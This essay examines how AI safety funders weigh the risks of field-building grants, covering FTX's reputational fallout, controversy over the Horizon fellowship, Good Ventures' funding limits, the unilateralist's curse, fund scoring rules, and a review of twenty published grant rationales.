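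The public barely noticed effective altruism's connection to FTX's collapse. *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?* collects several surveys from the following months. In one, only 13 of the 233 students who had heard of effective altruism mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked about it. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* found no dramatic rise in awareness of the movement by late 2023.

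In early 2025 Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults. It estimated that 16% had heard of FTX but only 1–2% clearly understood what effective altruism was. Among those who did, people who had also heard of FTX rated the movement 4.4 on average, compared with 5.6 for the rest. This comparison probably rests on a few dozen people, and those who follow the news closely enough to know about both may have been more critical to begin with.

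Records of what people did look worse than the opinion surveys. *How has FTX’s collapse impacted EA?* (2023) found that:

- The movement's newsletter had been gaining 289 subscribers a month and began losing 153 a month.
- New pledges to give through Giving What We Can fell by about 70%.
- EA Funds usually had 36% more donors in December than in November, but in 2022 it had only 6% more.

The timing suggests that FTX caused much of this, but it doesn't show how. People may have become disillusioned, but organisations also had less money for outreach, and at least one fundraising team was told to pause its campaigns that winter.

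80,000 Hours' figures showed no large effect. That may be because its readers come for career advice and its name doesn't mention effective altruism. AI safety projects may be similarly protected. In experiments by Rethink Priorities, described in *Testing framings of EA and longtermism*, the public generally preferred specific causes such as AI safety to effective altruism as a whole.

None of these surveys measured trust in AI safety organisations among the people who matter most to them, such as government officials and major donors. The 2023 summary mentions claims that FTX had "unusually spooked" people in policy, but has no data on them. Its information about donors comes from a few fundraisers, who reported that a couple of large donors had become more cautious about community-building, a few others were giving more to fill the gap, and most hadn't changed.

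### Fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described a Horizon Institute for Public Service fellowship that places technology experts in government. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first cohort. Fellows were working in federal departments, think tanks and the offices of three senators leading work on AI legislation.

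American law lets nonprofits pay such fellows' salaries, and other groups do so too. Critics mainly objected that Open Philanthropy had views on AI policy and financial and personal links to OpenAI and Anthropic. A congressional watchdog called the arrangement a conflict of interest. A former chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics thought it looked like an attempt to mask where the fellows came from. Some AI researchers also feared that the fellows would distract from present harms or promote licensing rules that protected the biggest companies.

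The article introduced effective altruism as a movement "made famous by disgraced FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried", although its case against Horizon didn't depend on him.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no policy goals, didn't select fellows for their views on long-term AI risk and didn't steer them to particular offices. But Politico had found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, and that it valued ideological diversity. Zwetsloot also said that Horizon was now independent of Open Philanthropy, but didn't answer when asked how much of its money still came from there. The Washington Examiner later reported that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023.

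Four days after the Politico story, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in a Fortune newsletter that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington", although much of Politico's evidence had come from Horizon's own website.

In 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* made the accusation again, this time about restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which some fellows had worked on. It repeated the watchdog's 2023 quotation about a conflict of interest. It also reported that Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, and that some fellows had published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI. Horizon again replied that it took no policy positions and that fellows' host offices directed their work.

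By September 2026, critics were targeting the whole network. *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026) reported critics' claims that Coefficient Giving's money supported a coordinated campaign of AI "doomerism". Two days later, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) linked allies of Anthropic to organisations that warn about AI, including Tarbell's fellowship for journalists.

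Government officials joined in the criticism. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Department of War post that read "Americanism, not effective altruism". *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by the advocacy group Bull Moose Project, puts Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried in a single "donor class" and lists the Center for AI Safety among that class's front groups.

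No one has shown that these attacks made the fellowships less effective. Forlini cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and reports that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the administration's campaign began. But congressional offices could become less willing to host fellows even as voters worry more about AI. Horizon could test whether this happened by publishing how many offices asked for fellows each year, before and after each wave of coverage.

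The Horizon case also shows why screening out misconduct offers limited protection. The critics objected to who had paid for the fellowship, which a background check on its staff would not have changed. Nobody in these stories accused a fellow of fraud or abuse.

### Low risk and obviously low risk

Moskovitz and Tuna had begun limiting their exposure before the attacks of 2025. In 2024 Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, announced in *An update from Good Ventures* that Good Ventures was leaving several areas that made up less than 5% of its annual giving. Its leaders wanted fewer strategies, ones they believed in and had time to engage with. Good Ventures published no list of the areas. Berger said it would not take up research on whether digital minds deserve moral consideration, and commenters said the same of work on wild animals and invertebrates. Support for the community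 around LessWrong also ended.

Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone runs LessWrong and had lost funding for most of its projects, gave his explanation in a podcast, *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*. He claimed that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation sometime between mid-2023 and early 2024. He said that from then on, a grant had to be obviously low in reputational risk, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

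A funder who accepts only projects with an obviously low risk of scandal may reject many others whose risk is also low. Suppose the funder is considering 100 equally valuable projects, ten of which would cause a scandal. Of the 90 harmless ones, 30 look odd to an outsider. A funder who investigates carefully would approve all 90, but might also approve two of the ten bad ones. A funder who accepts only projects that look safe at first sight would approve 60 and, in this example, none of the bad ones. The stricter rule gives up 32 projects to avoid two scandals, so it is worthwhile only if one scandal does more harm than 16 projects do good.

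The podcast's hosts acknowledge that it is one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode but sent a written reply, which the hosts read out at the end. Berger had already conceded part of Habryka's case in the discussion of the 2024 announcement. He wrote that Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for grants that might use up Good Ventures' limited attention. He also accepted that its staff could no longer make a "non-trivial" share of their most valuable grants, but thought that whether the change was "huge" was a matter of judgement.

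Moskovitz objected to the word "reputation" and called "PR risk" too narrow, because controversial grants also caused him stress and used up energy, attention and political influence, which he had less of than money. But his account of how the limits came about supports Habryka's explanation. He wrote that Good Ventures first tried to judge grants individually, but first impressions didn't predict which ones he would later regret. He also didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to rely on it, so he made broad cuts.

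### Whose reputation the limits protect

Moskovitz wrote that he no longer wanted to be responsible for the LessWrong community "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value). He would rather give up some good than pay for things he disliked, such as a platform for a speaker he loathed, so his limits on funding that community did not simply reflect a judgement that the grants did more harm than good.

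Donors are entitled to make that choice, but others shouldn't read a rejection made on these grounds as evidence that a project is harmful. Good Ventures' limits can still benefit the field if they save attention for better grants. Moskovitz gave an example of how much attention one grant took. In 2019 his foundation made a grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin, but many people in the city blamed Moskovitz anyway, and a public explanation helped only a little.

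Moskovitz also once suggested giving money to an independent body that would choose its own grantees. His staff told him critics would still hold him responsible. He wrote that FTX's arrival as a second large funder hadn't protected him either, because outsiders saw him as a follower of Bankman-Fried.

He hoped that other donors would take over the areas he left. That may not reduce the risk to the field at all, because journalists can still connect a project's scandal to AI safety, whoever funded it. One commenter pointed out that news articles still described Lighthaven, Lightcone's venue in Berkeley, as belonging to effective altruism, and that new donors might be less careful than Good Ventures.

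Another commenter pointed out that most of the bad press had concerned work Good Ventures was keeping, especially on AI risk. Moskovitz replied that he belonged to the "less is less" school of public relations. Later events support the commenter's point, since the attacks of 2025 and 2026 were about AI policy and warnings about AI, and hardly about insects or digital minds. The cuts didn't keep Moskovitz out of the news, though there might have been more attacks without them.

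Avoiding association can also do harm. Habryka called the policy a "blacklist" of people and conclusions, and argued that it excluded Lightcone from funding even though thousands of people working on AI safety used its services. He also described a chilling effect in which researchers who depend on one large funder may avoid certain topics or colleagues, and may avoid more than they need to if the funder won't say where its limits are. Moskovitz accepted, on Habryka's evidence, that the policy had this unintended effect, but said he kept his reasons vague because critics used any detail against him.

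Distancing a programme from its funder or from effective altruism can also look like concealment. Horizon's critics objected to Open Philanthropy's money and also suspected that a separate organisation was there to hide it. A programme that plays down its links to effective altruism gives journalists something to reveal, which it can avoid by listing its donors and their shares of its budget.

The limits may also have made the field look more partisan. Good Ventures had been reluctant to fund AI policy work on the political right. In October 2025 Berger announced that it would consider more such work case by case, and would also support work on digital minds. A year later, Fox News called Moskovitz a Democratic megadonor, and the Bull Moose Project complained that nearly all the network's political donations went to Democrats. Earlier grants to conservative groups might have given AI safety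 more defenders among Republicans, though they wouldn't have changed Moskovitz's political donations.

### Putting a number on the damage

No evaluator seems to have published an estimate of the reputational harm that one field-building grant could do to other projects. A rough one could use

**expected loss = p × n × b × x,**

where p is the chance of a scandal, n is the number of other programmes it affects, b is the benefit each of them normally produces in a year, and x is the number of years' worth of that benefit each one loses.

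Take a fellowship that adds 20 safety researchers, alongside 19 similar fellowships, and suppose it has a 2% chance of a serious scandal.

| Effect on each of the other 19 fellowships | Researchers lost if the scandal happens | Expected loss | Share of the fellowship's own benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses 1% of its benefit for a year | 3.8 | 0.08 | 0.4% |
| Loses 10% of its benefit for a year | 38 | 0.8 | 4% |
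| Loses half its benefit for two years because a shared funder cuts back | 380 | 7.6 | 38% |

These inputs are invented, but they show that the funder's reaction could matter much more than the applicants'. MATS rejects most applicants, so it could still fill every place with a tenth fewer applications. The loss would matter only if the people who stayed away were unusually good. But if its main funder halved its budget, MATS would have to cut places immediately.

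The FTX scandal doesn't seem to have put applicants off for long. The steep fall in MATS's acceptance rate after 2022 is consistent with this, although growing interest in AI may have hidden some of the damage. A funder could better estimate such damage by recording each time it rejects or shrinks a grant because of another project's scandal, and what it thought the grant was worth.

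## The unilateralist's curse and screening for harmful projects

A funder who rejects a project because it looks harmful does not stop it if a more optimistic funder then pays for it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse this problem, the unilateralist's curse, and suggest solutions in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

One of their examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century many people could have released rabbits there, but almost no rabbits lived in the wild. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier who thought that a few "could do little harm", imported a dozen or two. Their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

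The unilateralist's curse arises even if everybody wants what is best for the world and nobody is biased towards action.

### Five funders and one project

Suppose five funders consider the same project. Its true value is V, where 0 means that it does as much good as harm. Each funder's estimate is V plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each funds the project if its estimate is above 0.

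If V is −1, a funder gets the decision wrong only when its error is greater than 1, which happens 15.9% of the time. All five get it right with probability 0.841⁵, or 42%, so the chance that at least one of them pays is

1 − 0.841⁵ ≈ 58%.

With two funders the chance would be 29%, and with ten it would be 82%.

Vetoes cause the opposite problem. If V is +1 and any of the five can block the project, at least one of them does so 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse myth in which the dead god Baldr can return only if everything weeps for him, and one giantess refuses.

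| Who decides | Chance that a project worth −1 goes ahead | Chance that a project worth +1 doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five can fund it | 58% | 0.01% |
| One of the five, chosen in advance | 16% | 16% |
| A majority | 3% | 3% |
| The average of the five estimates | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of the five can block it | 0.01% | 58% |

The unilateralist's curse is worse when more funders could pay for a project. Hardly anyone but Coefficient Giving could have made its $160 million grant this year, so it had little reason to worry that it was merely the most optimistic of many potential funders. But dozens of people could pay $20,000 for a student group. The curse is therefore worst for cheap projects, which include much of field-building.

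Tight budgets give some protection against funding harmful projects, because a funder who can afford only the best applications rejects those that look only slightly better than nothing. That protection shrinks as money becomes plentiful.

### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is for funders to share their evidence and reasoning before deciding. But this takes time, funders may not know who else is considering a project, and people who have seen the same facts can still disagree.

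A funder can also allow for the chance that it is the most optimistic. Sensible bidders at an auction similarly bid less than they think an item is worth, because the winner tends to be whoever overestimated it most. A funder's decision matters only if nobody else would pay, and in that case the others probably judged the project less favorably. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious to be if the true values of projects are spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Each funder should pay only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two funders, or above 1 when there are four.

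If four funders follow that rule, the chance that a project worth −1 goes ahead falls from about 50% to 9%. A project worth +1 still gets funded 94% of the time.

The 100-person fellowship described at the start had a similar history, since three funders thought it would probably do harm before a fourth paid for it. Suppose the fourth funder's estimate was +1. On the same assumptions, it should have expected a true value of +0.5 before hearing about the others, because high estimates are partly luck. Once it learned that all three had estimated a negative value, it should have expected about −0.4, and even an estimate of +2 wouldn't have justified paying. In practice, many rejections mean only that the money ran out or the project was outside a funder's remit, so a fourth funder should find out why the others said no.

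*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that if every funder is so cautious that it never acts, a funder learns nothing from the others' inaction and may as well trust its own judgement again. The essay's solution is for each funder to act on a favourable impression only some of the time. In its example, 15 people are each right 75% of the time. They should act on a favourable impression about 15% of the time, and a harmful project then goes ahead 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone follows their impression. A majority vote would bring this below 2%. Funders are unlikely to randomise their grant decisions, but the comparison is a strong argument for talking to each other instead of relying on private caution.

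The third remedy is to defer to the group when acting, while still thinking for oneself. American microbiologists did this in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. They settled on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following February. Funders could hold a vote, or each could estimate how a vote would go and act on that.

It's hard to say who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people are unable to launch an initiative only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea and so never prepared for it. Someone who concluded in 2015 that recruiting for AI safety would speed up AI is unlikely to run a field-building fund today, so a poll of current funders leaves out many of the sceptics.

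### Shared mistakes and useful dissent

The arithmetic so far assumes that funders make independent errors, but AI safety funders often read the same essays and consult the same experts. Shared errors make the curse milder but voting much less reliable. If half of the variance in each funder's error is shared, the chance that at least one of the five pays for a project worth −1 falls from 58% to 41%, but the chance that a majority approves it rises from 3% to 11%.

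A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* describes a population in which 90% of people take their opinions from one guru. Their agreement looks like a large majority but amounts to a single opinion. The commenter advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", meaning they should form their own views and then combine them for important decisions.

The essay itself objects to conformity more broadly. It argues that unilateral action has mostly done good, and that dissenters already face enough pressure without a new principle of deference. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour their principle, since most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues with access to the Pentagon Papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. But they reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have helped in the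 past by offsetting too much deference to authority.

The Long-Term Future Fund was the first to fund Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety. Other funders then doubted the value of reaching the public that way, so a vote among funders would probably have blocked the grant. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* counts it among its team's better grants and credits Miles's work with reaching hundreds of thousands of new people. The people who made the grant chose this example, so it is weak evidence of how often similar grants fail.

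Conformity also favours people who already have power. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, gives the hypothetical example of mafia bosses whose cartel survives because each defers to the others. Funders are not a cartel, but several own shares in frontier labs. If they had to agree before anyone could fund a campaign to restrain the labs, their shares might lead them all to make the same mistake.

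Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that institutions often manage the curse already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are designed to catch such problems. A small grant for a pilot fellowship is similar if a larger funder will examine the results closely before funding an expansion. But closing a fellowship can't undo the effects of an AI company that an alumnus has already founded. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, weakly regulated areas and new technologies, and that future AI fits all three categories.

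### Scores from −5 to +5

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, where some former managers of the Long-Term Future Fund continue part-time, publishes its scoring rule. A lead assessor writes up each application's benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers may then read both and add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average is above a threshold, "likely set to between 2.5 and 3". Reviewers then check matters such as charity law.

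Averaging scores makes it hard for one enthusiast to push a project through. If the lead gives 5 and three colleagues give 0, the average is 1.25, below the threshold of 2.5. But a strong objection affects the result more than strong support does. A score of −5 is 7.5 points below the threshold, while a score of +5 is only 2.5 points above it, so even three scores of +5 can't lift the average above the threshold if the fourth score is −5.

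| Number of people scoring | Average the others must exceed if one person gives −5 and the threshold is 2.5 |
|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | Impossible |
| 5 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 3.3 |

In a small fund, a single score of −5 works as a veto. The managers may want this for projects that could do serious harm, but it relies on people using −5 sparingly.

The average is also less reliable if scorers influence each other or choose which projects to score. Colleagues who read the lead's write-up first will tend to repeat its mistakes, and managers who are indifferent to a project may not score it. Both problems would be smaller if a few managers, chosen at random, had to score each application before reading the write-up.

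Averaging estimates within each fund also reduces the unilateralist's curse between funds. If five funds each averaged five independent estimates, there would be a 6% chance that at least one would fund a project worth −1, compared with 58% for five people each acting on their own estimate.

Besides scoring grants, the ARM Fund tries to screen out those with "a sufficiently high probability of large downside risks". It is particularly concerned about work that could make AI progress significantly faster or easily contribute to safety-washing. It gives no figure for either, so it is unclear whether a fellowship that sends a tenth of its alumni into capabilities work would pass. There are also almost no past decisions to infer this from. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, the fund has announced no grants on its website and considers only opportunities it finds itself. It put about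 $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, which has its own process.

By contrast, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund described its philosophy in 2022 as funding projects if at least one manager was excited about them, with a high bar for anyone else to veto. This is close to the first row of the table of decision rules. It suits projects like Miles's videos, where the worst likely outcome is that few people watch.

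For policy and biosecurity, though, the managers often asked an outside expert, and they usually rejected the project if the expert opposed it. If any of five managers can champion a project but one independent expert can block it, a project worth −1 goes ahead 9% of the time and one worth +1 is rejected 16% of the time. That is a sensible compromise for risky projects if the expert sees things the managers don't.

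The fund's managers said they disagreed most about applications with both a large upside and a large downside, such as those from promising people with warning signs in their past. They also disagreed about unusually high stipends and about research that one manager thought could save the world and another thought useless. They disagreed more often when a grant's path to impact was indirect, as with outreach. Field-building grants often have such a path, so evaluators probably make large errors in judging them, and larger errors make the curse worse.

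### The dispute over policy projects

The fund's caution about policy led to a public argument in August 2022. In *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*, weeatquince (2022) complained that the fund advertised for policy projects but almost never paid for new ones. weeatquince knew of five seemingly competent applicants whom the fund had rejected. Some applicants reported hearing that their projects had serious downside risks that the fund couldn't specify, or that an anonymous person had vetoed the projects. Another reported worry was that a project might succeed and then be hard to shut down.

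Asya Bergal, who headed the fund at the time, confirmed that the bar was much higher for projects that dealt with policymakers than for policy research. The fund had supported three such projects in the previous year. Bergal listed four ways they could do harm:

- They could promote harmful policies.
- They could make an issue partisan.
- They could leave policymakers with a bad impression of people who care about the long-term future.
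- They could take up the space, so that later projects felt obliged to work through them.

The last of these applies to field-building too. A weak AI safety group at a university may discourage better organisers from starting another.

Bergal relied heavily on advice from other people in policy, partly because a badly run project could hurt their own projects, which made them "genuine stakeholders" in the decision. But these advisers disagreed surprisingly often, so the fund's decisions depended heavily on whom it asked.

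weeatquince worried about what happens when several experts can each say no. If each has an independent 16% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, two of them block it 29% of the time and three block it 40% of the time, although none of them has an especially high bar. A manager replied that the fund rarely asked more than one or two experts, but allowed that it might be asking more of them about policy grants than about others.

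Another commenter said that funders were not specifying the harms they feared, estimating their probability or considering the risks of doing nothing. The commenter also thought lobbyists, officials and other interest groups would stop most bad policy ideas. Bergal accepted that the first two harms were very unlikely for most grants, but mainly answered that none of the rejected projects seemed to have a huge upside and that the fund had too little time to quantify the risks of every application.

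That is a reasonable way to save time, but it means that risk was often not the main reason for a rejection. An applicant who hears only about downside risk might spend months making a project safer when the fund mainly doubted the quality of the applicant's policy proposals.

Outsiders couldn't check the fund's judgement, because nearly all policy applicants asked it not to publish a write-up. According to one manager, it often referred the good applicants to private funders instead. The public record therefore understates how much policy work the fund helped.

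weeatquince also argued that money can make a project safer, for example by paying for someone who is good at communications. A funder who worries about misconduct at a fellowship could similarly offer to pay for a proper complaints process before deciding to reject it.

### More donors, fewer separate judgements

Many people can now approve a small AI safety grant on their own. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has about 40 "Speculators", each with a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for fast grants. Manifund, a platform for public funding proposals, lets its regrantors make independent decisions. BlueDot has made more than 1,200 grants, nearly all of them in 2026. If 40 people each evaluated a project whose true value was −2, and their errors were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, at least one of them would back it 60% of the time.

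The larger donors are pooling their decisions. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second donor in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and both are backing Lightcone Commons. The Commons has one application form and 15 confirmed evaluators, and it imports applications from other platforms. It expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round.

The Commons also invites "direct grantors" to pay projects immediately without asking anyone. It then repays them from the first money it allocates to those projects in its next round. If it allocates nothing, the direct grantor presumably bears the cost, and so has a good financial reason to predict what the other evaluators will think. Making that prediction is close to holding the imaginary vote that Bostrom and colleagues describe.

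The Survival and Flourishing Fund mixes several decision rules. A grant from a single Speculator guarantees an application a place in the next round, where other people examine it more closely. Some of the round's recommendations come from a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which averages the evaluators' inputs. In 2026 these made up $10.4 million of the $63 million recommended. Most of the rest followed individual evaluators, so a project could still do well with one strong supporter. The later stages can't recover money that has already gone out. In October 2026 the fund withdrew a recommendation because of the recipient's public statements, after an earlier Speculation Grant had been paid.

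The company that runs the fund's rounds added another check this year. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* explains that the company asked outside organisations for their opinion on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose balance of good and harm was in dispute. They could answer positive or negative, or abstain. Nine organisations took part, including the Center for AI Safety. Their opinions weren't binding, but the company used them to decide which grants to object to. Organisations in the same field know a lot about the applicants but may also compete with them for money and staff.

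The process went badly. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, the company's chief executive admitted it had caused "confusion and uncertainty", and that some applications its evaluators had recommended did not go through. The company also said its earlier messages had wrongly described the panel as able to approve or veto grants. Evaluators and applicants need to know in advance who can block a grant, or they will reasonably feel that someone has overruled them in secret.

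Pooling also means that the same people judge applicants more often. Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund and evaluates for Lightcone Commons, and Caleb Parikh advises the fund and also evaluates for Lightcone Commons. When EA Funds and Open Philanthropy set out to reduce their overlap, a reader of the *EA Funds organisational update* welcomed the prospect of a "less unipolar" funding ecosystem. A shared platform gives funders better information but makes their decisions somewhat less independent.

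New donors have the most to gain from that information. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which announced a public database of funding opportunities, says that experienced grantmakers' opinions stay in private conversations that newcomers never hear. A newcomer who doesn't know that three funders have investigated a project and found a serious problem could easily be the one who funds it. The platform's first round gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants, and the plan was to publish every application, review and decision. Public reviews let applicants answer their critics, but reviewers will be reluctant to say publicly that they distrust someone.

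Private warnings can be more candid, but they are harder to correct. Bergal said that the Long-Term Future Fund had sometimes rejected projects because of what someone said about the applicant, and had kept this from the applicant to protect the source. A good applicant who needs only one of five funders will almost always get funding if the funders judge independently. But if all five rely on the same report, and it has a 16% chance of being wrong, the applicant has a 16% chance of being rejected by all five and may never learn why.

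Reports of abuse often need to be confidential. For ordinary doubts about competence or strategy, funders could share their reasons but not their scores, and give the applicant a chance to respond. Each funder could also record its own score before looking up the others' decisions.

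## What published grant rationales say about harm

Most funders publish only a sentence or two about each grant, so outsiders can rarely tell whether anyone weighed its harms. The Long-Term Future Fund sometimes published several pages about a single grant, which makes its reports the best public record of how grantmakers think about harm from field-building.

### Twenty rationales

A sample of 20 rationales gives a rough picture. Eight come from the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report and seven from its next report, *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021). Three are longer explanations of grants the fund made between January 2022 and April 2023. The other two are Open Philanthropy's pages about 2024 grants to BlueDot and MATS.

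The sample includes all of the fund's full explanations of grants for teaching, training, mentoring or gathering people. Programmes count if they covered AI safety, catastrophic risks in general or the long-term future, and grants to individuals count if they paid for training in AI safety. Grants that mainly paid for research, books or podcasts do not count.

Six of the 20 rationales name a possible harm. The table marks a harm as "judged" if the writer said how likely or serious it was or let it affect the decision, and as "mentioned" if the writer only named it.

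| Grant | Possible harm | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp, $85,000 | A weak camp holds back the field in Europe, participants fall out or waste their time, better camps lose out | Judged, partly from a survey of alumni |
| Online course on the economics of AI, $71,500 | Distorted ideas put off the right people and attract the wrong ones | Judged unlikely |
| Extra money for a doctoral student, $41,869 | A larger field has higher communication costs and perhaps a worse reputation | Judged, as a reason to support existing researchers |
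| Part-time doctorate for a researcher at a government-affiliated laboratory, $100,000 | The laboratory loses useful work | Mentioned |
| Fees for a master's degree, $27,645 | The student harms the field in some unspecified way | Judged, with no strong warning signs |
| Workshop in Japan, $72,827 | The company running it gains influence | Part of a numerical discount |

The 14 rationales that mention no harm cover David Krueger's laboratory, three other doctoral students, two grants to a Swiss summer programme, Stanford's existential risk group, a programme for high-school students, the Centre for the Governance of AI, career support for new researchers, a retreat for contest winners, BlueDot, and two rounds of funding for MATS.

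| Effect | Given a number | Judged | Mentioned | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants move into capabilities work | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| An AI company gains credibility or influence | 1 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Dilution of the field | 0 | 3 | 0 | 17 |
| Work or talent lost elsewhere | 0 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| Damage to the field's reputation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 19 |
| Other or unspecified harm | 0 | 2 | 0 | 18 |

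The camp and the doctoral student's grant each appear in more than one row. The total of six is debatable. A stricter reader would count five, leaving out the remark about the master's student because it is so vague. A more generous reader would count seven by adding the Swiss programme, which one manager called fairly safe because its organisers had run events without notable problems.

No rationale in the sample mentions that participants might go on to make AI more capable, although critics of field-building raise this more than almost any other effect. The fund's managers knew about the problem. In 2019 the fund gave someone $10,000 to study AI safety before starting a doctorate. The manager who recommended the grant feared that a conventional academic path would lead directly into capabilities research, and thought such research generally harmful even when the researcher cared about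 safety. In February 2023 the fund paid $8,200 for a project moving from capabilities to safety research. In both cases, capabilities work was mentioned as something the grant would help prevent.

### A workshop worth a quarter as much

The only number attached to a harm concerns a two-day workshop in 2023. Conjecture, an AI safety company, wanted to bring together about 40 people, half of them AI researchers from Japan and the rest alignment researchers from Britain and the United States. Caleb Parikh, who evaluated the request, liked the idea because almost nobody had promoted AI safety to strong researchers in Asia.

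Parikh also had concerns about Conjecture's leadership and didn't know whether the workshop would give the company more influence. Parikh doubted whether the grant would change anything, because an organisation with flexible money has an incentive to ask funders to pay for its most attractive project, then spend the money this frees on something less valuable. The fund made the grant even though Parikh estimated that these problems together made it about a quarter as cost-effective as it would otherwise have been, a figure Parikh warned wasn't particularly reliable.

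The discount covers both a possible harm and a possible lack of benefit, so readers can't tell how much of it was for Conjecture's influence. Multiplying by a quarter also can't represent a net harm, because the result never falls below zero. Suppose the workshop does 4 units of good and 3 of harm. Its net value is 1, which is a quarter of 4, as the discount gives. If it does only 2 units of good and the same harm, its net value is −1, but the discount still gives +0.5.

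Conjecture later told Parikh that some of the Japanese participants were thinking of starting an alignment organisation. This suggests that the workshop influenced people, but it doesn't show whether Conjecture's own influence grew.

### Harms that managers judged small

Bergal recommended funding Anton Korinek's economics course for advanced students, which was still in development, hoping it would find a few economists who wanted to work on the long-term effects of AI. Bergal saw a risk that a course designed for broad appeal would misrepresent the case for caring about the far future. That might discourage people who would have agreed with the real argument and attract people who didn't understand it. Bergal thought such misrepresentation unlikely, having skimmed the materials, watched parts of the lectures and found Korinek careful. Bergal worried more that the course would have no effect,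 because the first run aimed for only 50 students.

Bergal mentions the same danger and several others in an appendix to the 2026 case for capacity-building, but declines to set out the arguments in detail. The note on Korinek's course is more useful to a critic because it gives Bergal's reason for thinking the harm unlikely in this case, and others could check that reason by watching the lectures.

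Adam Gleave's rationale for the doctoral student has the clearest argument about dilution. Gleave would rather have 10 researchers who each produce 1.1 units of research than 11 who each produce 1. Both groups produce 11 units, but the larger one spends more time communicating. Gleave also thought that a field's reputation depends partly on the average reputation of its researchers and affects who joins later. It follows that a funder should pay slightly more for extra work from someone already in the field than for the same work from a newcomer, though Gleave didn't say how much more.

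That argument would lower the value of nearly every recruitment grant, but no other rationale in the sample uses it. When Gleave himself argues for funding Krueger's laboratory in the same report, he counts new doctoral students as a benefit and subtracts nothing for the size of the field. He may have thought the correction was too small to matter.

The grant for a part-time doctorate went to Aryeh Englander of Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, who would work half-time while studying. Evan Hubinger called the grant "quite marginal", partly because the laboratory would lose work that might have been directly useful. But Englander needed a doctorate to lead a safety project there, and Hubinger thought the laboratory might become a major developer of AI and wanted people who understood safety to be inside it if that happened. Hubinger was applying the argument for working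 inside a frontier lab to a laboratory close to the American government. In the rationale, Hubinger doesn't discuss whether such people might also make the laboratory better at building AI.

### AI Safety Camp

The $85,000 grant to AI Safety Camp got the fullest discussion of harm in the sample. Oliver Habryka had recommended funding the camp twice before. In April 2019, one of his two main fears was that conflict between people at the camp could become serious, since reviews of earlier camps suggested it had affected many participants. He also feared that, with few alternatives in Europe, the camp might become the centre of the field there, so a poor one could cause lasting problems. At the next grant, he was more uncertain about the camp than about any other project he recommended, because he had seen little evidence that it produced good work.

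For the 2021 grant, Habryka surveyed some past participants and spoke to alumni who had since done promising work. Some reported very substantial benefits and none reported substantial harm. As far as he could tell, everyone he contacted thought the camp had been, at worst, slightly less valuable than what they would otherwise have done. He also thought there was enough demand for several such programmes, so funding this one wouldn't crowd out better ones. Refusing the grant was unlikely to lead to a better programme, since few similar ones existed.

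This was a serious attempt to look for harm, but it had gaps. Alumni who went on to do promising work are the least likely to think the camp harmed them. Alumni can report a wasted month, but most wouldn't notice if the camp had lowered standards across the field. The Long-Term Future Fund didn't publish the number of replies, and in its 2021 report it reprinted the concern about conflict without saying whether the conflicts had stopped.

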